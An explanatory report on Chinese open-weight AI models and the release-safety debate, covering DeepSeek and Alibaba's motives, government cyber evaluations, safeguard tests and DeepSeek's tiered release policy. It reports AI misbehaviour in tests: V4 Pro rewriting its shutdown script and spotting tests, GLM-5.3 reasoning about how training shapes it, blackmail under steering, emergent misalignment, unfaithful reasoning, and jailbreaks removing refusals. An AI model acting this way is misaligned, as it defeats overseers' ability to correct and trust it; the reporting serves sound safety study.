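# Chinese open-weight AI models and the safety debate: what DeepSeek and Qwen changed

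## What DeepSeek and Alibaba released, and the reasons they gave

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released two large language models for anyone to download, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, has released models under the name Qwen since 2023. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

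Several Western developers keep their best models on their own servers, partly to prevent misuse. This precaution is less effective if people can download a model nearly as good from elsewhere. How much less effective depends on what the Chinese companies published and how good it was. Their reasons for publishing also matter, because they give some indication of whether the companies will continue.

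### Weights, and what a download leaves behind

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. R1 has 671 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's own service, either a chat website or an API (a channel through which other programs send requests). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer usually keeps the training data and training code private, so "open source", the term most Chinese companies use, is not quite accurate.

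The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse certain requests. It can also run filters on its servers to check what goes in and out, and its staff can close the account of someone who keeps asking for malware. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is included when someone downloads a model's weights, so they can run the model without the filters or monitoring.

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also describes how users can undo refusal training by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The same report explains why a release can't be reversed. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which will deter casual users, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A company can fix a flaw in a closed model for everyone at once,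 but people running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model may never install the update.

### The case for restraint before 2025

OpenAI acted on an early form of this argument in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It published the full model that November, then released no other open-weight language model until August 2025.

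The argument for withholding weights is roughly that a model good enough at programming or biology to help a specialist may also help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen. While the model sits on the developer's servers, the developer can turn that person away, watch for repeated attempts and fix weaknesses as they are found. It permanently loses these powers once it publishes the weights. A developer who is unsure what a model can do should therefore delay publication, because it can't be undone.

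Supporters of open release had two replies. The first was that openness does a great deal of good. Researchers can examine a model they hold, a hospital can run one without sending records to another company, and people can adapt one to a language that no large developer would bother to support. The second was that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. Bengio and colleagues accept this as a sensible way to assess a release, but they warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can together produce a large increase that nobody decided to accept.

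In terms of marginal risk, withholding a model denies a capability only to people who cannot get a good enough substitute. The case for restraint therefore depended on substitutes being scarce, a premise it mostly left unstated. Before 2025 this premise was more or less safe, because the strongest weights were mostly in Western hands. Meinhardt and colleagues recall that ChatGPT took many people in China by surprise in late 2022, and that many Chinese labs at first built their own models on top of Llama. The premise was never completely true, since Meta, an American company, was giving Llama's weights away. Still, a small number of firms in a few countries held most of the important models, and persuasion or regulation could in principle reach all of those firms, which did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

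### The releases

The table lists the four most influential releases. Their dates and licence terms come mainly from Meinhardt and colleagues.

| Model | First release | Licence | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 19 September 2024 | Narrower terms for the versions with 3 billion and 72 billion weights than Alibaba later gave Qwen3 | Good enough that DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on it |
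| DeepSeek V3 | 26 December 2024 | Limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use | Close to leading closed models in DeepSeek's own tests |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | MIT, which allows almost any use | Comparable to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks |
| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | Apache 2.0, nearly as permissive | Qwen held the top open-weight place on Chatbot Arena, a ranking by users' votes, in August 2025 |

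R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the best-known model of that type, and R1 matched o1 on some tasks but not all. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that users adopted V3 and R1 because the models were free, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, and that few of those users needed the best model available. "Good enough" is also the relevant standard for the argument about restraint, because someone who wants to misuse a model may not need the best one either.

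Companies report many of these scores themselves, and developers can tune a model to do well on a public ranking, so small differences mean little, but the broad order is harder to dismiss. On 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the top American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena. One was the original R1, which was almost eleven months old.

The licences loosened as the models improved, which matters to businesses but hardly at all to someone planning a crime. The order in which DeepSeek published its work matters more for safety. It published its technical report on R1 two days after the weights. A 12-page safety report followed only later, with a peer-reviewed version of the paper, when it was too late to hold the model back. DeepSeek also released V4's weights openly, and they were in general circulation by August 2026.

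### What the companies said

DeepSeek's fullest statement of its reasons is an interview that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024, before most people outside the field had heard of the company. Liang argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving technology, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. Liang saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as its staff and what they had learned, and said that the company lost little by publishing and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. Liang called openness more a matter of culture than of commerce, and added that the culture helped attract people. When asked, Liang said DeepSeek would not follow others in later closing its models.

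The founder gave two reasons, research culture and recruitment, which are hard to separate because a culture that engineers admire also helps to recruit them. DeepSeek gives a third reason in an undated public description of how it trains its models. It says that it wants to promote "technological inclusivity", and that it therefore publishes all its weights under the MIT licence, along with a technical report for each model.

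Neither text answers the case for restraint. DeepSeek's description discusses misuse and mentions safety assessments and red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave), but its general position is that "the technology itself is neutral; risks arise from its practical application". A supporter of restraint could agree with that and still object that, with R1's weights released, nobody in particular is in a position to prevent harmful applications, whereas the developer of a closed model is.

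Alibaba's stated reasons are more plainly commercial. It is China's largest cloud provider, and it promotes Qwen as an "AI operating system" on which other companies can build. The weights cost nothing to download, but running a large model takes many expensive chips, which a company that has built its product on Qwen may well rent from Alibaba. Until August 2026, Alibaba charged developers who ran its open models on its cloud and mostly did not charge those who ran them in their own data centres. In November 2026, its chief executive told investors that AI products had brought in 17.9 billion yuan that quarter, 49 per cent of the cloud unit's recurring revenue from outside customers, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026).

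DeepSeek has no cloud business of its own, so this motive cannot explain why it released the weights of V3 and R1. The two companies both release open weights but have different businesses, and there is no reason to expect them to stop at the same time.

### What analysts infer

The companies' own accounts leave out some likely reasons. Graham Webster, who co-wrote *Beyond DeepSeek*, sets out several in a later article, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The most concrete is a shortage of chips. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and a start-up that needs its chips to train its next model has few left to serve customers. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, and the company still gets the attention.

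Liang had complained about the chip embargo in the 2024 interview but did not link it to openness. There is some later evidence for the link. Lv (2026) reported in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* that OpenCode, an open-source community outside China, warned in August 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Flash was short of capacity because of "unprecedented traffic volume". This shows that the shortage was real, but not that it was why DeepSeek published.

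Webster's other suggestions are more speculative. Open release helps a young company attract investors and recruits, as DeepSeek's rivals saw when it became famous. People who build on Chinese technology may come to think better of China. Capable free models also lower the prices that American companies can charge, which may please officials in Beijing who resent the chip controls. Meinhardt and colleagues add that once some Chinese labs had succeeded with permissive licences, competition made it hard for others to stay closed. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among the country's strongest advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

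### Beijing's position

The Chinese government could stop the companies from releasing open weights. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks some observers misread this as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risk. Openness was the first of four views Xi offered on the international development of AI, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese policy has long paired development with security, and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, which predates today's language models. Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and security and has not yet decided how to balance them.

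That reading seems right, and it fits what officials have allowed. They permitted the release of DeepSeek V4 and two strong models from other Chinese labs, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, so they evidently judged the risk of those three acceptable. Those decisions are little guide to how they will treat the next model. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches domestic networks closely and running the largest models at full capacity requires millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems is a more likely trigger. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego similarly told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China may find open-weight models too dangerous to release as they approach the cyber and biological risks of the leading American models.

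State media were meanwhile presenting open weights as the safer choice. In September 2026, after several American models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, Xinhua, the state news agency, ran a Korean-language article, *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026). It recommended open-weight models as cheaper and less likely to leak a user's data, and noted that OpenAI had used a Chinese one to investigate its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The article did not discuss how someone might misuse a downloaded model.

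Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek succeeded with little direct government support, if any, so it would also be a mistake to treat the company as an arm of the state. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level symposium only after V3 had drawn wide attention.

### Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max

Two decisions Alibaba made in the second half of 2026 make it possible to compare what the company said with what it did. Alibaba sells its most capable models under the name Max. Since launching that line in January 2025, it had kept the models' weights closed and published smaller Qwen models alongside them. In the spring of 2026, it described this arrangement as offering open models in "developer-friendly sizes", as quoted in the newsletter AI Central.

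On 3 August 2026 Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model so far, and promised to release the weights the following week. It released them that month, the first time it had done so for a Max model. The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model fifth in the world and second among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3.

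The downloadable version of Alibaba's model handles only text, while the paid service also takes images and video and accepts much longer inputs. Under the licence, a company that earns more than $50 million a year from selling access to the model, or from a coding assistant built on it, must negotiate separate terms. Before the release, Reuters reported that Alibaba wanted a share of such companies' revenue, as retold in 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* ("Is open-source AI's free lunch over?", 2026).

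Alibaba gave no reason in its announcement for opening the model. Lv read the decision as a bid for influence after DeepSeek and others had won customers with free models. The timing fits that reading, since Alibaba first showed Qwen3.8-Max days after Moonshot made Kimi K3 available.

On 16 November Alibaba launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the company promised smaller open versions soon. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the decision with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. Alibaba was returning to its practice for most of the previous two years, so "retreat from openness" is too simple a description.

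Alibaba does not appear to have explained the change. Its launch post does not address the Max weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. In prepared remarks to investors three days later, the chief executive praised the model but did not mention open weights.

Safety may have been a reason for withholding the weights, but Alibaba did not cite it as one. The company did take safety measures. Stan reports that it removed training data likely to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Removing data is one of the few precautions that remain fairly effective after a release, because a downloader cannot easily restore what the model never learned. A developer that had done this would have somewhat less reason to withhold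 the weights on safety grounds.

Money is the more obvious possible motive. Once weights are public, any hosting company can sell access to the model and undercut the developer's price, which is presumably why the Qwen3.8-Max licence singled out large resellers. An earlier DeepLearning.AI article, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, inferred from a run of closed models in early 2026 that Alibaba cared more about earning revenue from its best models than about having them widely used.

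Company statements could not settle the question of motive, even if Alibaba had made one. Firms write them for customers, recruits and regulators, and are unlikely to volunteer an awkward reason such as a shortage of chips. But a statement can commit a company publicly. DeepSeek's promise to publish all its weights under the MIT licence is specific enough that outsiders will notice if the company breaks it.

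A company's actions are better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives, but only when its possible motives favour different decisions. Nearly all of them favoured releasing R1. Alibaba had a reason to release Qwen4-Max's weights, because it wanted wide access, and a reason to withhold them, because it wanted to sell API access. It withheld them. Revenue probably mattered more, though an undisclosed worry about misuse or private pressure from officials would have led to the same decision. If the reason was commercial, losing customers to a rival's free model could lead Alibaba to release the weights of its next flagship without considering the danger of misuse.

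## Whether withholding weights still delays anyone

Withholding a model's weights affects only people who lack a good enough substitute, so the delay it still causes depends on who is looking for one and how quickly they can find it.

### Who waits

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this argument into a small mathematical model. An actor who cannot use the withheld model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ. The chance of finding one next month is then the same however long the search has lasted, and the average wait is 1/λ. By time t the actor has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). If the developer had published the weights at the start, that probability would be 1. Release therefore adds the following amount to the actor's expected capability at time t, where q is the model's usefulness to that actor:

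q·e^(−λt)

The amount is largest at release and shrinks towards zero, because the actor would probably have found a substitute eventually. The rate λ covers every route to a substitute, including stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary, training a copy on a hosted model's answers and downloading a rival's model. Commey gives each route its own rate and adds them up, so a new route shortens the wait even for someone who already had several.

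A state agency or a large criminal organisation can pursue many of these routes at once, so its λ is high and withholding delays it little. Casual attackers would misuse a model that was easy to get but won't go to much trouble for one, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them almost all of q. Defenders, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, often have few routes as well, so withholding may delay them longer than it delays serious attackers. Commey's illustrative figures give well-equipped attackers an average wait of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years. By the formula, after one year release has added 39 per cent of q for those attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders.

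Commey still does not conclude that release is better, because release also equips casual attackers and nobody can reverse it if something goes badly wrong. Serious attackers may also get more out of a model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, withholding the weights makes attackers wait six months on average and defenders two years, but the model is five times as useful to the attackers. At the one-year point, release adds slightly more to the attackers' capability than to the defenders' (0.68 against 0.61).

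Commey then compares four policies: hosted access only, early access for chosen defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Each came out best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards won most often, in 44 per cent of them, but these shares are not probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, hosted access won almost as often. Hosted access won 2.5 per cent of the combinations where casual misuse was low and 38 per cent where it was high. How quickly serious attackers find substitutes mattered less, with hosted access winning 25 per cent of the combinations where they were slow and 13 per cent where they were fast.

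Commey assumes that each group's wait is independent of the others', but an open release by DeepSeek or Alibaba supplies all three groups at once, so applying this result to the Chinese releases is an inference. Casual attackers, whom withholding used to hold back best, gain the most from such a release, while well-equipped attackers gain the least because they had other routes. Hardware is still a barrier, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, but a person without them can pay a hosting company for access. If the inference is right, a Western company that keeps a model closed now holds back casual attackers only until someone in China publishes one that is good enough for their purpose.

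### How far behind the open models are

Two government bodies have tested how soon that happens for cyberattacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 74 per cent of them, DeepSeek V3.1, released the same month, solved 40 per cent, and R1, released about seven months earlier, solved 17 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, V3.1 was within a point of GPT-5. Anyone who judged DeepSeek by general rankings in 2025 would have overestimated how much it could help a hacker.

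The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a software vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for a technically minded novice to suitable for someone with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind used simulated networks with planted weaknesses, where the model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

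On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Based on these results, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range describes the best open model, and V4 Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the leaders. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

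CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result with different tests. It found that the model matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber skills and GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability. The gap still varied by task, as it had in 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 93 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but 44 per cent against 80 on a test of rewriting programs in another language.

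A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest advances in cyber skill that AISI had recorded. When Kimi K3 came out in July, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2 had stopped at step 11. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never took full control, which the best models did in about half the cases. The testers called these results preliminary and switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability.

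Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company on its own if someone gave it a way in, although the simulated network had no active defenders. An attacker with that kind of target doesn't need a model as good as the best American ones. Price also matters to someone who plans many attempts. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, though V4 Pro got less far.

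Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, later tested the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at the company's request. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of both the best closed and the best open-weight models in all five areas tested. The model could help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

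### What a few months are worth

Commey's formula gives a rough idea of how the narrower gap changes the effect of withholding weights. Suppose, for illustration only, that an attacker's average wait equals the midpoint of AISI's range, which is 8 months for most of 2025 and 5.5 months for mid-2026. After a year, release adds about 22 per cent of q with the 8-month wait and about 11 per cent with the 5.5-month wait. By this measure, withholding a model achieves about half as much over a year as it did for most of 2025.

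Over a shorter period the loss is much smaller. Three months after release, an average wait of 5.5 months still leaves about 58 per cent of q, compared with 69 per cent for a wait of 8 months. Withholding can therefore keep a capability from many attackers for a few months, which is useful if defenders repair their systems in that time. Commey calculates that if defenders need two years on average to finish and attackers need three months to find a substitute, defenders with a one-year head start finish first only about 11 per cent of the time.

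These percentages do not estimate real delay, because attackers may wait for more or less time than the gap between release dates. Those who steal a closed model or buy access to it may not have to wait for an open one. Others may have the weights for months before they have the hardware or skill to use them. Those who need only last year's level of ability no longer have to wait. The gap also comes from closed models that an open one has since matched, so it is weak evidence of how long the newest models will keep their lead. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the advances of April 2026. Commey concludes that no one has yet measured the rate at which attackers find substitutes.

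AISI also says that its cyber results cannot be used to infer other capabilities, and there are good reasons not to apply them to biology. A computer can check whether an attack in a hacking exercise worked. Biology tests mostly measure knowledge, and a person who wanted to cause harm would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro beat human baselines on selected biology tests and might make some laboratory problems easier to solve. The close scores on general science suggest that open models may lag less in biological knowledge than in hacking, but that is a guess, and these tests do not measure the gap in months.

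### How well the safeguards held

A substitute is less useful to an attacker if it refuses to help. AISI reports that safeguards rarely interfered with its tests, though V4 Pro refused a few tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment. GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious cyber requests even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat refusal training). But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

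CAISI tested the model with its refusal training in place. Someone who downloads the model could remove that training, so CAISI treats its findings as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse it.

DeepSeek had published similar findings about its own models in September 2025, in the safety report that accompanied the R1 paper in Nature. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that the company tested R1 and V3 with both standard benchmarks and its own methods. Parameter's *deepseek flags safety bypass risks in open ai models* reports that both scored slightly above average for safety in a comparison with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under jailbreak attacks, every model, including the American ones and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, gave more harmful answers, and open models were the most vulnerable. DeepSeek rated R1 "relatively unsafe" without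 further protection, and people who download the model receive it without that protection.

Concordia AI measured how much external filters protected V4 Pro. Jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters raised its resistance to such attacks by 18 to 47 points, most in biology. With the filters on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI says that DeepSeek did not review the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. Stan notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) that the American research group FAR.AI had also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

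The same assessment included a shutdown test, in which V4 Pro rewrote the script that would have shut it down in 40 per cent of relevant cases without filters and 12 per cent with them. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported a very similar figure a month earlier, from a different test. In October another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, which disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of cases after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2 per cent when explicitly told to allow it. Concordia AI's 12 per cent shows the effect of filters, while Fangcun's 2 per cent shows the effect of an instruction that anyone running a downloaded copy can add or leave out. Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro often seemed to recognise standard shutdown tests as tests, so 40 per cent may be a poor guide to how it behaves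 in ordinary use.

### DeepSeek's release rule

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that bases release decisions on whether substitutes are available. The policy reaffirms the company's commitment to open weights but requires separate approvals for publishing a model's weights and for offering the model through DeepSeek's own service. The fullest account of the policy is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules: not every model can be open-sourced").

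DeepSeek assesses each model for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then assigns a tier. The areas have separate tiers because a model with an average overall ranking may still be the most dangerous in one area.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
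|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines; measures against misuse, preferably ones that still work after release; consideration of a phased release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The same analysis must show a documented safety margin below the red lines; approval by the ethics committee |

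The tiers follow the logic of Commey's formula. When a model is in L1, everyone can already download a stronger one, so its release adds little. An L2 release gives people an ability they could previously get only through a company's monitored service. At L3, even a paying customer may have no equivalent, so publication would add the most. Going by Concordia AI's results, the August version of V4 Pro would have fallen into L1 in every area, and the policy would not have held it back.

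DeepSeek also promises to test every candidate for open release the way a downloader would run it, without the filters on its servers. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

A rule based on comparison makes DeepSeek's caution depend on what other companies do. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any less dangerous. A new closed model can also move it from L3 to L2. DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which partly addresses the warning by Bengio and colleagues about a series of small increases. But the tiers have no separate threshold for cumulative risk.

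The policy also relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). DeepSeek says the teams that evaluate a model will be independent of those that manage its release, but all of them work for a company that benefits from releasing it.

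With each new model, DeepSeek will state which risks it evaluated, summarize the results and give its reasons for publishing. It has not committed to publishing the full analysis behind a safety margin. If it releases the weights of an L3 model, outsiders will know that the company found the margin sufficient, but they may be unable to check how large it was.

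## How safety researchers use Chinese models

Supporters of open release count safety research among its main benefits, and researchers do now use Chinese models a great deal.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 that had used a language model between January 2023 and June 2026. The search used classifiers trained to tell these papers from ones that only mentioned a language model. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026.

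| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Much of this use is in China. Among papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China, after adjusting for date and research field. The shares using other open-weight models were 15.0 and 18.5 per cent respectively, so the gap does not simply reflect a preference for open weights among Chinese institutions.

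These figures cover all of science, and the share in safety research may differ. The right-hand column is probably the better guide, because Dunivin treats papers that compare several model families as a rough stand-in for research on AI itself.

### What researchers can do with the weights

A language model computes its answer in many layers, each producing a long list of numbers. Someone with the model's weights can record these numbers, change them partway through the computation and see how the answer changes. A hosted service normally returns only the answer. Some companies will fine-tune a closed model for a customer, but they decide which data and methods to accept. They can also update or retire the model, whereas a saved copy of the weights stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment on it years later.

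Research on emergent misalignment uses all of this. The term comes from Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on code with unacknowledged security flaws could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, giving answers that ranged from misogyny to a stated wish to destroy humanity. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, asked whether the effect depends on the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 pieces of insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA, which takes less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

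Each trained model then gave 800 answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another Qwen model judged the answers, and its verdicts on misalignment matched GPT-4o's in 97.8 per cent of 678 checks. The model trained with LoRA gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for the fully fine-tuned one. LoRA, the method most people can afford, was therefore riskier than full fine-tuning in this test.

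Drake and Eberstadt then averaged the models' internal activity during misaligned answers, subtracted the average during aligned ones, and treated the difference as a direction they could add or remove. When they added it to a model that shared only its initial training with the model it came from, 2.83 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for a random direction. Removing it from a model trained on openly harmful advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent.

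Pushing a model away from this direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the misaligned share from about 24 to about 50 per cent, and the share rose in all three runs. The first result seemed to support this approach, so a developer who relied on it alone could have made a model much worse. The experiments cover one model family, and some rest on a single training run.

Other researchers had studied the same model family, which made it easier to test rival explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and proposed that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier safety training. Drake and Eberstadt measured this erosion in their own models. The erosion was large, but it also occurred without emergent misalignment, whereas movement along their direction occurred only with it.

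AISI has used a Chinese model to check a method from a Western lab. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that its staff used Z.ai's GLM-5 to repeat experiments by Anthropic. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being tested, then measured how often it resorted to blackmail. Alterations derived from unrelated material, such as where a book was placed, changed the blackmail rate just as much. If this result holds, a change in behaviour after such an alteration is poor evidence that test awareness caused it. The article is an AI-generated summary of a forum post, so its details are less certain than those of the Qwen experiments.

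### What the written reasoning reveals

Developers can catch a reasoning model's bad intentions by reading its written steps only if those steps include what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and, when the model follows the hint, checking whether its written steps mention the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to mention a hint that influenced their answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of the answers it had influenced, so a reader would have missed its influence in about one in four. Chen and colleagues had earlier put R1's figure at 39 per cent.

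*Lie to Me* suggests that its hints were more explicit and its judge more lenient than in the earlier test. It also used R1 through a hosting service, which may have updated the model since then. If both teams had run the same saved weights, they could have ruled out an update as the explanation. Researchers who use an open-weight model through a hosting service therefore lose part of the advantage of open weights.

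While reading transcripts of routine tests, Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how training might change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model reasoned, unprompted, that its developer might use its output for training and that what it did now could become more likely later. This is worrying because a model with bad goals would need this kind of reasoning to fake good behaviour during training and so keep those goals. GLM-5.3, however, seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted.

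Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the model began to reason about how to earn them. They want to study how the habit changed over the course of training, but they can't do that with only the finished weights, and only Z.ai could show them the earlier stages.

### Results that may hold only for Qwen

When so many researchers use one model family, they can mistake its peculiarities for general facts about language models. The best-known example involves a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report a gain of 21.4 points with random rewards, compared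 with 29.1 with correct ones.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had already seen the problems in MATH-500, a widely used test. When they gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplied the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figure fell to zero. The team then generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have memorised. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

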